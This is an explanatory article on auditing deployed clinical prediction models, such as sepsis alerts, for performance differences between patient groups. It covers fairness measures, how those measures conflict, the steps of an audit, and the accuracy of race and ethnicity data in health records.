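# Auditing deployed clinical AI for performance differences between patient groups

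## What a subgroup audit of a clinical model is

A subgroup audit, which some researchers call disaggregated evaluation, measures how well a clinical prediction model performs in separate groups of patients, such as women and men. The model has already been trained and is usually in use in a hospital. For each group, the auditor compares the model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. The groups are often based on protected attributes, such as race, sex, age or disability. Law or ethics forbids unjustified unequal treatment based on these attributes. The best-known subgroup audit, published in 2019, showed that an algorithm US health systems used to pick patients for extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients.

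### From patient record to treatment

A clinical prediction model uses facts in a patient's record to score the risk of an outcome, which may be a disease the patient already has or a future event. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target because early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths. One widely used sepsis model comes from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the model in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

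The model's inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The software computes a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Each health system sets a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis. The clinician may order tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert. A group of patients can fare worse at any of these steps. For example, the model may give them lower scores for the same illness, or clinicians may dismiss their alerts more readily.

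### What an average can hide

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated this model on 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals around Boston. They counted a stay as flagged when the score reached 25, the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Sepsis developed in 1,049 stays, and the model flagged 650 of those beforehand. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, was therefore 62%. The picture changes when the stays are split by age (the flagged counts for each age group follow from the published percentages):

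| Age | Stays with sepsis | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 19 | 35% |
| 34–69 | 445 | 262 | 59% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 369 | 67% |
| All | 1,049 | 650 | 62% |

The model missed almost two thirds of the young patients with sepsis. This barely affects overall sensitivity, because those patients account for only about one in twenty sepsis cases. Even if the model had missed all 54 of them, overall sensitivity would still have been 60%. Overall sensitivity weights each group by its number of cases, so it mostly reflects performance in the largest groups.

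### The measures

Sensitivity covers only one kind of mistake. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through 32 measures on a single set of patients. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They applied it to 894 women with a threshold of 10% risk, which amounts to accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each cancer that gets the extensive surgery it needs. The women fall into four cells:

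| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Statisticians call a patient who has the outcome an event, so this table holds 434 events. Three measures come straight from the counts:

- Sensitivity is 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, is 296 of 460, or 64%.
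- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is 414 of 578, or 72%.

The PPV is the most useful measure for a clinician looking at an alert, because the clinician knows that the model flagged the patient but does not yet know the outcome.

Other measures use the scores themselves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. The 434 women with cancer and the 460 without form 199,640 pairs. ADNEX gave the woman with cancer the higher score in about 91% of them, for an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

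Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. Among women with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should have cancer. The simplest check is the O/E ratio, which is the number of observed events divided by the number expected, calculated as the sum of all the predicted risks. For ADNEX, the predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers and 434 occurred, giving a ratio of 1.23. A value above 1 means that the model underestimated risk. The ratio can be exactly 1 even if the model overestimates risk in some patients and underestimates it in others, because these errors can cancel out. Van Calster and colleagues therefore also want a plot of observed against predicted risk.

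A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, yet no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. A milder version of this problem appeared in the Boston sepsis data. Among patients under 34, the AUROC was 0.87, slightly better than the 0.86 for everyone. Young patients with sepsis tended to score above other young patients, but most of their scores were below 25. An auditor who compared only AUROCs would have found nothing wrong. Sensitivity was highest among patients over 69, but specificity was 68%, so the model also flagged about a third of the older patients who never developed sepsis.

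### Before release and after deployment

Testing a model before release is usually called validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, distinguish between internal validation, which uses the same data source the model was developed from, and external validation, which uses new data, such as data from other hospitals or later years. They object to calling any model "validated", because performance varies with place and time. For example, Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems, and the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. This variation makes a vendor's subgroup results a poor substitute for a hospital's own.

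An audit after deployment uses the hospital's own patients, threshold and local adjustments. It is also harder to interpret than earlier testing because clinicians have been acting on the scores. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the outcome, the record shows a false alarm. In a simulation by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16. Observed sensitivity then fell about 40% below its true value and observed PPV about 65% below, although the model had not changed.

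The error can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly through orders for cultures and antibiotics, which alerts can prompt. They had some reason to think the effect was small, because the recorded sepsis rate did not change significantly after the new model arrived, and the model replaced an older one in the same workflow. However, clinicians may respond to alerts more often in one group than in another. Errors in either direction would then differ between groups, and could lead a subgroup audit to find a false performance gap (the difference in a measure between two groups) or miss a real one.

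Tuttle and colleagues avoided this problem because the model was running silently, computing scores that no clinician saw. But their figures describe the model just before it went into use, and in its standard version, not tuned to local patients.

### Predictions and the care that follows

Besides predictions, an audit can examine what clinicians do in response to alerts. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.8 million primary care alerts at a New York health system, on matters such as screening, vaccination and medication. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of them. After adjustment for the specific alert and clinician, a patient's race or ethnicity had no statistically significant association with whether the clinician acted.

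The types of alerts that fired did differ by race. The likelihood of a medication alert relative to a preventive-care alert was less than half as high for Black patients as for White patients. Some of this difference may reflect different medical needs, which the researchers could adjust for only roughly, using a comorbidity score and the number of diagnoses. A hospital that checked only how clinicians respond to alerts would have missed the difference.

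An accurate model can still harm patients. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients whose predicted outlook is poor, those patients may then do badly, which confirms the prediction. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, and show that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after deployment while it worsens patients' outcomes. Equal sensitivity and calibration across groups therefore do not show that the model helps each group.

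### The steps of an audit

An audit of predictions proceeds in roughly this order:

1. Fix the clinical use and the groups. The auditor writes down which decision the model supports, for which patients and at what threshold, and names the groups before seeing any results. Wong and colleagues chose age, sex, race and ethnicity.
2. Join the predictions to demographic and outcome data. Besides the model's output, the audit needs metadata, the recorded facts about each patient and each prediction. Among them is the outcome label, the recorded answer against which the auditor judges the prediction. The auditor also has to settle what counts as one prediction. On the same patients, Tuttle and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.86 with one score per hospital stay and 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour.
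3. Compute the measures for each group, with their uncertainty. The Boston data held 77 sepsis events among Black patients. The model flagged 60% of them, and a 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from roughly 49% to 70%.
4. Interpret the gaps. Wong and colleagues found that performance tracked each group's underlying sepsis rate, and saw no major deviation beyond that. But they compared AUROCs and typical scores, not sensitivity by group, so a gap like the one among young Boston patients could have escaped them. *KAISEN* (2026), a test of audit methods on synthetic data, lists three readings of a clean result: the disparity is absent, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small to show anything. The printed output is identical in all three cases.
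5. Decide. The hospital can keep the model, add safeguards, recalibrate it, narrow its use or pause it. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* works through the case of a chest X-ray classifier. Where a group has too few events for a stable estimate, the hospital's committee records an evidence gap instead of assuming safety, and may require closer review by a radiologist.
6. Repeat. Patient populations and coding practices shift, and gaps can widen with them. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, recommends recalculation at set intervals under a named, accountable person.

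Current practice falls well short of this list. The same review calls for hospitals to set a minimum standard for every group in advance, and not to deploy the model in any group where it misses that standard. None of the studies the review covers had set such a standard, and only one had reported subgroup performance in the recommended way.

### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) is an early description of such a procedure for medicine. It adapts a general framework for auditing AI by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues and keeps its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering the documents, the data and, where possible, the model), testing, and reflection. Auditors look for any pattern of error that could hurt patients, not only performance gaps between demographic groups. Before testing, they list the ways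 the system could fail along the care pathway and rank them by severity, likelihood and how easily staff would notice them, a method engineers call failure modes and effects analysis.

Auditors review individual errors, test subgroups, and run adversarial tests, which use difficult or altered inputs. An audit of a hip fracture detector shows how reviewing errors can prompt a subgroup test. The detector's overall error rate was 2.5%. While reviewing its mistakes, the auditors noticed repeated cases of abnormal bones and joints, for example from Paget's disease. They then labelled every such case in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them. A breakdown by age or sex would not have isolated these patients. Liu and colleagues still treat subgroup results as tentative until confirmed in a larger sample, because tests on small groups can miss real gaps and repeated comparisons can produce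 spurious ones.

They divide the work between developers, who can change the model, and users, meaning the hospitals and clinicians who can change only the way they use it:

| Stage | Developers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Define the intended use and anticipate its effects | Check the intended use and define the effects they want locally |
| Mapping | Identify known risks from evidence and training data | Map the care pathway, the relevant subgroups and the way to capture outcomes |
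| Artifact collection | Describe the training and test data | Describe the data from deployment |
| Testing | Review errors, test subgroups, run adversarial tests | The same, with adversarial tests if possible |
| Reflection | Retrain the model, move the threshold, or change the workflow or intended use | Add human oversight, limit use or withdraw the model |

Liu and colleagues want developers to let hospitals run the model on local cases and see its output, even if the code stays secret. They also want developers to give hospitals a datasheet showing which patients were scarce in the training data. Users should report errors to regulators, including those that staff caught before they caused harm. Developers and hospitals can also agree in advance on a minimum level of performance, below which the hospital stops using the model immediately.

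Liu and colleagues warn that withholding a model from a group for which it performs poorly, which may look like a hospital's safest remedy, can legitimise a two-tier service in which some groups receive worse care. They do not settle who should run the audit, because it requires computing, statistical and clinical skills that standard medical training does not combine, but they prefer that developers and users do it together.

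## Which performance measures to compare

A model can perform equally in two groups on one measure and unequally on another, so whether an audit finds a gap can depend on which measure it uses. *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025), a review of 41 studies, lists 62 fairness metrics. Only one measures clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do patients more good than harm.

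### Four kinds of equality

An auditor can look for equal error rates, PPV, calibration or net benefit across patient groups. In the formulas below, TP and FP count the flagged patients with and without the outcome (true and false positives). FN and TN count the unflagged patients with and without it (false and true negatives). N is the number of patients in the group and t is the threshold.

| Criterion | What should match between groups | Formula |
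|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) |
| Predictive parity | PPV | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Calibration within groups | Observed outcome rate at each predicted risk | Among patients with score s, a share s has the outcome |
| Equal net benefit | Good done minus harm done, per patient | [TP − FP × t / (1 − t)] / N |

The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, or 1 minus specificity. Equalized odds matters to patients who do not yet know whether they are ill. It requires that ill patients have the same chance of being caught in each group, and that well patients have the same chance of a false alarm. Predictive parity matters to the clinician, who wants an alert to mean the same thing whichever group the patient belongs to. Calibration extends this requirement to every score, including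 those below the threshold.

### Two groups, one calibrated model

Suppose a model flags patients above 20% risk, and each score equals the patient's true risk. Group A has 800 patients at 5% risk and 200 at 40%. Group B has 900 at 5% and 100 at 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 120 | 85 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 120 | 60 |
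| PPV | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 90% |

The model gives the same score to patients with the same risk, and the hospital applies the same threshold to everyone. PPV is equal in both groups, yet the model misses a third of the cases in group A and more than half in group B. This is because the model flags only high-risk patients, who account for 80 of the 120 cases in group A but only 40 of the 85 in group B.

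Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is higher in group B because B has more healthy patients whom the model correctly does not flag. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) therefore separates accuracy, which depends on how common the outcome is, from sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. But the example shows that sensitivity and specificity also vary with the mix of risks in a group.

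### Why the criteria conflict

No adjustment to this model could make all the rows match. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the constraint from the definitions of the measures. With p for the share of a group that has the outcome:

False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

For group A this gives 0.136 × 1.5 × 0.667, or 13.6%. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, the ratio of false positive rate to sensitivity must differ between them, so at least one of those two rates must differ too. The exceptions are a model that makes no false positives and a model that flags no one with the outcome.

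Chouldechova was explaining a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. Defenders replied that the score was calibrated by race. Both claims were roughly right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, and the formula gives PPVs of about 62% and 59%, respectively.

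Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in concurrent work that Chouldechova credits, proved a version that needs no threshold. Let x be the average score of patients with the outcome and y the average score of patients without it. In a calibrated group the predicted risks add up to the number of events, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to:

p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same p, unless prediction is perfect (x is 1 and y is 0). In the example, x is 28% and y is 9.8% in group A, while x is 21% and y is 7.3% in group B.

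Equal outcome rates make it possible to satisfy all the criteria but do not guarantee it. Group C, for example, has 900 patients at 5% risk and 100 at 75%. It has 120 cases per 1,000, as group A does, and its scores are just as correct. Its PPV is 75% and its false positive rate is 2.8%. Chouldechova writes that calibration implies equal PPV, but this holds only when the flagged patients in each group have the same average risk.

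An auditor who finds a gap should therefore look at how predicted risk is spread in each group. Van Calster and colleagues say every evaluation must report four things: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of predicted risks shown separately for patients with and without the outcome. Drawing this last plot for each group shows whether different risks could account for a gap in sensitivity. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) concentrates on the causal question of why the risks differ.

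### Ranking within and between groups

Some auditors avoid thresholds by comparing each group's AUROC. For this reason, *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the gap between the highest and lowest group AUROC as its main fairness measure. The comparison can raise a false alarm because AUROC also depends on how widely risk varies within a group. In the example, AUROC is 0.77 in group A and 0.70 in group B, counting ties as half, although every score is correct.

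A serious fault can also leave the AUROC unchanged, as in the ADNEX example where every probability was divided by 100. Patients in a hypothetical group D have the same risks as those in group A, but the model gives them scores of 2% and 16% instead of 5% and 40%. The AUROC is still 0.77, but the model flags nobody in group D, and the O/E ratio is 2.5.

The fault appears when an auditor ranks patients from different groups against each other. Kallus and Zhou's cross-group AUROC, or xAUC, is the probability that a random patient with the outcome from one group scores higher than a random patient without it from another. A group D patient with the outcome outranks a group A patient without it only 58% of the time, while a group A patient with the outcome outranks a group D patient without it 95% of the time. If a hospital filled a limited number of care programme places from the top of the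 list, patients in group D would lose out.

With k groups, an auditor has k² such values to read. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one number per group instead. This group-level AUROC uses every pair of patients, one with the outcome and one without, in which at least one belongs to the group. The paper also builds a parallel measure from the concordance index, which is related to AUROC and measures how often patients who have the event earlier received higher scores.

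They tried both on PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for the risk of cardiovascular disease. The test data came from the US health records of 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event during an average follow-up of seven years.

| Group | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance | AUROC within group | Group-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
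| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

PREVENT ranks patients about equally well within each racial and ethnic group. Differences appear when patients are compared across groups, but their direction depends on which of the two new measures is used. PREVENT performs better for Asian and Hispanic patients than for the others on group-level concordance, but worse on group-level AUROC. For publicly insured patients, group-level concordance is lower than the within-group figure, while group-level AUROC is much higher. Wang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Their results are good evidence that within-group figures miss some differences in performance, but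 they don't reliably show which patients PREVENT ranks badly.

Another weakness of a single number per group is that it ignores which of the two patients in a pair belongs to the group, a simplification that Wang and colleagues present as an advantage. In the example with groups A and D, the 58% and the 95% then average out to a group-level AUROC of 0.77 for both groups, so the measure would miss the fault that cross-group comparison is meant to find. An auditor with only a few groups does better to read all the xAUC values alongside each group's O/E ratio.

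### Net benefit in each group

Net benefit puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale. As in the ADNEX example, the threshold determines how many false alarms offset one case found. At a threshold of 20%, that number is four. Per 1,000 patients, the model's net benefit is therefore 80 − 120/4 = 50 in group A and 40 − 60/4 = 25 in group B.

The same arithmetic shows what it would cost to force equal sensitivity:

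- To raise group B's sensitivity to 67%, the hospital would have to flag 333 patients at 5% risk. It would find 17 more cases and raise 317 more false alarms. Net benefit would fall from 25 to −37.5, so group B would be better off without the model.
- To lower group A's sensitivity to 47%, the hospital would have to ignore 59 patients at 40% risk. It would miss about 24 more cases, and nobody in group B would gain.

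*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) repeats the criticism that equalized odds tends to produce this second kind of equality, by "levelling down" the better-served group. The criticism is strongest when the scores are correct, as they are here. If group B's sensitivity were low because the model underestimated the patients' risks, as it does for group D, correcting the scores would help those patients and harm nobody.

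Ordinary net benefit is itself misleading between groups. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does more harm where the disease is common. The formula omits the burden of disease because that burden is the same for any two models tested on the same patients. It is not the same for two groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues put it back:

Subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

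Here λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents in a correctly flagged patient. The measure equals 1 for a group free of the outcome and 0 for a group in which everyone has it and nobody receives treatment. If treatment prevents half the harm, using the model raises the measure from 0.880 to 0.905 for group A and from 0.915 to 0.928 for group B. Group A gains more but remains worse off, while comparing sensitivities would have identified only group B as disadvantaged.

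Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the idea on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. They built a model to refer people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme, with a threshold of 15% and λ of 0.58, taken from a trial of such a programme. Without any programme, subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people was 9,801 in the white group and 9,380 in the Asian group. With the model, these figures rose to 9,808 and 9,435, and the gap shrank by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A version of the model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group and reduced that group's gain by 32.

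They also simulated referring a random 5% of people, which reduced the gap by 25 but did so by making both groups worse off. An auditor who tracked only the gap would have counted this as progress, so an audit has to report the level in each group as well as the difference.

A second case was lung cancer screening when scans are scarce. With scans for only 3% of people, the choice of threshold changed the overall result by at most 0.8 per 10,000, but changed the result for the most deprived fifth of the population by 4.2 per 10,000. A health service could therefore favour that group with little loss overall.

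The method depends on assumed values for λ and the threshold, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest trying a range of each. It also relies on the recorded outcomes being accurate.

### When pooling hides or creates a gap

Subgroup net benefit is collapsible, meaning that its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the parts of that population. Sensitivity is also collapsible, with each part weighted by its number of cases. But if two groups' cases are distributed differently across the parts, the overall gap in sensitivity between the groups is not an average of the gaps within each part.

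Suppose a sepsis model catches 80% of cases in intensive care and 40% on ordinary wards, regardless of the patient's group. If one group has 80% of its cases in intensive care and the other has 20%, their overall sensitivities are 72% and 48%. This 24-point gap comes from pooling the two settings, since the model is equally sensitive for both groups within each setting.

Overall sensitivity can also hide a difference between groups. If the first group's cases are now split evenly between the two places, its overall sensitivity is 60%. The second group's is also 60% if three quarters of its cases arise in intensive care and the model catches 70% of its cases there and 30% in the other place. The overall figures are then equal, although the model catches a smaller share of the second group's cases in both places.

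An auditor should report both a pooled figure for each group and separate figures for the few divisions that matter to care, such as the hospital unit or the reason for admission. Neither is the right measure in general. The separate figures show whether the model works equally well for similar patients in different groups. The pooled figure shows how many of a group's cases go unnoticed, and these missed cases harm patients on a ward where the model works badly, even if it works equally badly for everyone there.

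AUROC is not collapsible, because a pooled AUROC includes pairs of patients from different groups and no within-group AUROC does. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), a statistics paper on mapping, constructs a case in which the AUROC is 0.73 for a whole region but 0.47 and 0.50 in its two halves, no better than guessing. The same happens with patients. Bell, Scott and Glasziou (2022), in *Analyses within risk strata overestimate gain in discrimination*, studied coronary calcium scans for predicting risk and found that discrimination was worse within every risk stratum than in the whole population. A good overall AUROC may therefore mostly reflect a model's ability to tell old patients from young ones.

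The odds ratio, which logistic regression produces, is not collapsible either. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) demonstrates this for treatment effects in four strata. A weighted average of the strata's risk differences gives the overall risk difference exactly, but no weighting of their odds ratios gives the overall odds ratio. In an audit, suppose a model catches 50% of cases in group A and 20% in group B at one hospital, and 80% and 50% at a second. The odds ratio is 4 at each hospital. If each group has half its cases at each hospital, the pooled odds ratio is 3.4, while the difference is 30 percentage points both at each hospital and overall.

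When auditors use logistic regression to adjust for another factor, the odds ratio can shift even if that factor explains none of the disparity. Converting the results to differences in percentage points removes this problem. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes an analysis where this matters. Anterior, a company whose software decides whether insurers should approve treatment in advance, ran logistic regressions with one control variable at a time to see whether a single factor explained any disparity.

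### Matching the measure to the decision

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, conclude from the incompatibility results that the choice of measure depends on the clinical use. It helps to consider what happens to patients when the model is wrong about them. Chouldechova assumed that a flag leads to a harsher penalty, so the harm came from false positives. In medicine a flag more often leads to help, which patients may not get if the model misses them. *KAISEN* prioritizes equal rates of missed cases between patient groups for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, because discharge planners use it to arrange support.

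| Use of the model | Compare first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for a treatable emergency, such as sepsis | Sensitivity, then PPV | A miss delays treatment, and too many false alarms teach staff to ignore alerts |
| Referral for an invasive test or major surgery | False positive rate and PPV | Healthy patients bear the harm |
| Risk quoted to a patient or checked against a treatment guideline | Calibration | The number itself drives the decision |
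| Ranking patients for scarce places | Calibration and xAUC | Patients from different groups compete |
| Decision to adopt, keep or withdraw a model | Subgroup net benefit | It weighs both errors and the existing burden of disease |

Calibration is worth checking whenever the model produces a risk estimate, because the hospital can often correct miscalibration in one group without harming another. Some systems don't produce risk estimates. Anterior's gives only a yes or no, so the company could not compare calibration.

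Measures that depend on a threshold mean little unless the threshold was chosen for a clinical reason. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) followed a sound order, first fixing a threshold that caught at least 85% of cases in a separate dataset and then calculating all fairness measures at that threshold. It named the sensitivity gap between men and women as the main fairness measure.

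### Differences, ratios and the tolerable gap

An auditor can express a gap as a difference or as a ratio. In the example with groups A and B, sensitivity and the share of missed cases both differ by 20 percentage points, but group B's sensitivity is 0.71 times group A's, while its share of missed cases is 1.59 times as high. Under a rule that no ratio may fall below 0.8, the model would pass on specificity (86% against 93%) and fail on false positive rate (13.6% against 6.6%), although the two rates always add up to 100% and so carry the same information.

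Differences also convert directly into numbers of patients. If sensitivity is 20 points lower in one group, 20 more cases are missed for every 100 people with the disease. For rare events, a small difference can hide a large disparity. If PPV is 2% in one group and 1% in another, the difference is only one point, but clinicians review twice as many alerts per true case in the second group. It is safest to report both groups' rates and the difference between them, and to use ratios mainly for calibration, where the O/E measure is already a ratio.

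The choice of comparison group also affects the measured difference. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* compares each group with all other patients. Many audits instead measure the gap between the best and worst groups, which tends to grow as the auditor adds groups, even if the groups differ only by chance.

No formula determines how large a gap a hospital should tolerate. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) uses limits of 0.05 for AUROC and 0.10 for the share of missed cases. Its model's largest gaps were 0.030 and 0.034, well within those limits. But the model missed about 39% of readmissions in every racial group, so it served them all about equally poorly. Groups A and B would exceed both limits even with scores that are exactly right.

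The limit is a judgement about how much avoidable harm is acceptable, and it is best set by the people responsible for the patients. In a hospital this would be the committee that approves clinical software, advised by the clinicians who act on the scores and by patients from the groups concerned. A developer has a commercial interest in a loose limit, and an analyst who has already seen the results can, even unintentionally, choose a limit that the model meets. The committee should therefore set the limit, the main measure and the action that follows a failure before anyone calculates a result.

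Auditors should also decide in advance how to treat results close to the threshold for statistical significance. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) audited a model that predicted readmission among patients with diabetes, and compared its sensitivity in women and men. Running the same model in an 8-bit number format, which stores numbers less precisely, raised the p-value for the difference from 0.0025 to 0.059. The difference was therefore no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level, although neither the model's training nor the patients had changed.

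## What patient records must contain

To compute any of these measures by group, a hospital needs to know what the model predicted, what happened to the patient, and which groups the patient belongs to. These facts are usually stored separately, for example in the software that runs the model, the clinical record and the registration system. An auditor has to join them into one table with a row for every prediction.

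### The fields

| Field | What to store | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and stay identifiers | The same codes in every system | The auditor cannot join scores to outcomes, or tell one patient with 480 scores from 480 patients |
| Score | Every score, including those below the threshold | Only the alerts remain, so there is no sensitivity, AUROC or calibration |
| Threshold | The value in force on that ward at that time | Sensitivity and PPV may describe a threshold that nobody used |
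| Model version | Version number and any local adjustment | Results from two different models get averaged together |
| Time | When the model produced the score and when the outcome began | Scores that came after the diagnosis count as successes |
| Site and device | Hospital, unit, and scanner or sensor | A gap between hospitals or devices looks like a gap between groups |
| Alert shown | Whether an alert appeared, and the response | The auditor cannot separate a missed case from a dismissed alert, or judge whether alerts changed the outcome |
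| Outcome | The answer, its source and its date | There is nothing to judge the prediction against |
| Each attribute | The most detailed answer the patient gave | The group disappears from the audit |
| How and when staff recorded the attribute | Who answered, which options the form offered, and the date | The auditor cannot estimate the error or notice that the categories changed |

A sepsis model that runs every 15 minutes produces 480 scores in a five-day stay. Staff can fill some gaps in the record afterwards by reading charts for the outcome or asking patients about their background. They can rarely reconstruct which threshold applied on a particular night or whether an alert appeared on a screen, so the software has to log those facts as it runs.

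Patient records should state which sensor took each reading, a detail that is easy to overlook. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, overestimate it in people with darker skin. A model that uses these readings may rate such patients as healthier than they are. If the record identifies the sensor, an auditor can check whether the model's performance gap between patient groups is smaller where staff use a more accurate sensor.

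### Race as an input and race as metadata

If a model uses race as an input, two patients who differ only in race may get different scores. An auditor can use race as metadata, to sort patients into groups after the model has scored them. Many developers have stopped using race as an input. For example, Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) describes PREVENT, the set of heart-risk equations from the previous section, as race-neutral. Wang and colleagues could compare PREVENT's performance between racial groups only because their test records contained race.

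Leaving race out of a model does not make it perform equally well for all groups. When developers removed ethnicity from the UK Biobank diabetes model, it underestimated risk in the Asian group. Other inputs can also carry much of the same information as race. Alderman and colleagues give insurance status as an example, and PREVENT includes the patient's zip code.

Alderman and colleagues ask developers to report and justify any use of race within a model and, separately, to report performance by group whether or not the model uses race. Objecting to race in a formula is therefore not a reason to delete it from the record. Where the law allows, the hospital can keep race data in a table that the model cannot read and join it to the scores only for the audit.

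### How accurate the records are

Researchers check demographic records by asking patients or parents directly. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, did this for 561 children at a Kansas City health system. The record matched the family's answer for about three quarters of them. Most mismatches involved children with more than one racial or ethnic identity, who made up 27% of the sample according to their families but only 12% according to the records.

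| Identity | Share the record identified when it was the child's only identity | Share the record identified when the child also had another |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 98% | 55% |
| Hispanic | 94% | 33% |
| White | 96% | 33% |

Race and ethnicity were unknown for only 3% of these children, so a hospital that checked only for missing data would have thought its records were nearly perfect.

Other US hospitals show the same weakness:

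- Proumen, Connolly and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, surveyed 117 inpatients at a teaching hospital in New York State. Race was wrong for 13% and ethnicity for 6%. It was wrong for every multiracial patient.
- In a paediatric emergency department, *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* found errors for 56 of 206 children, including all 15 non-Hispanic children with more than one race.
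- *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites an earlier comparison in which records identified 71% of Black patients and 84% of Hispanic patients, but rarely gave either label to anyone else.

Part of the cause is how patients are registered. Cowden and colleagues report that staff sometimes assumed a child's racial or ethnic identity to avoid an awkward question. The form was also confusing. Its "Ethnicity" field offered only a Hispanic option, and ethnic background was meant to go in an optional field called "Nationality".

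Gender identity is often missing from patient records. Proumen and colleagues found no entry for 85% of their patients, and cite a figure of 76% among 49,314 people admitted to Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. The recorded preferred language matched the survey answer for all 117 patients, but the survey was in English and all of them had chosen English. The result therefore doesn't show whether records are accurate for patients who prefer another language, for whom a language audit matters most. An earlier study they cite found 95% agreement.

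None of these studies checked disability data, and all their patients were in the United States. British hospitals use different ethnic categories, so they cannot apply these error rates to their own records and need to check a sample of them.

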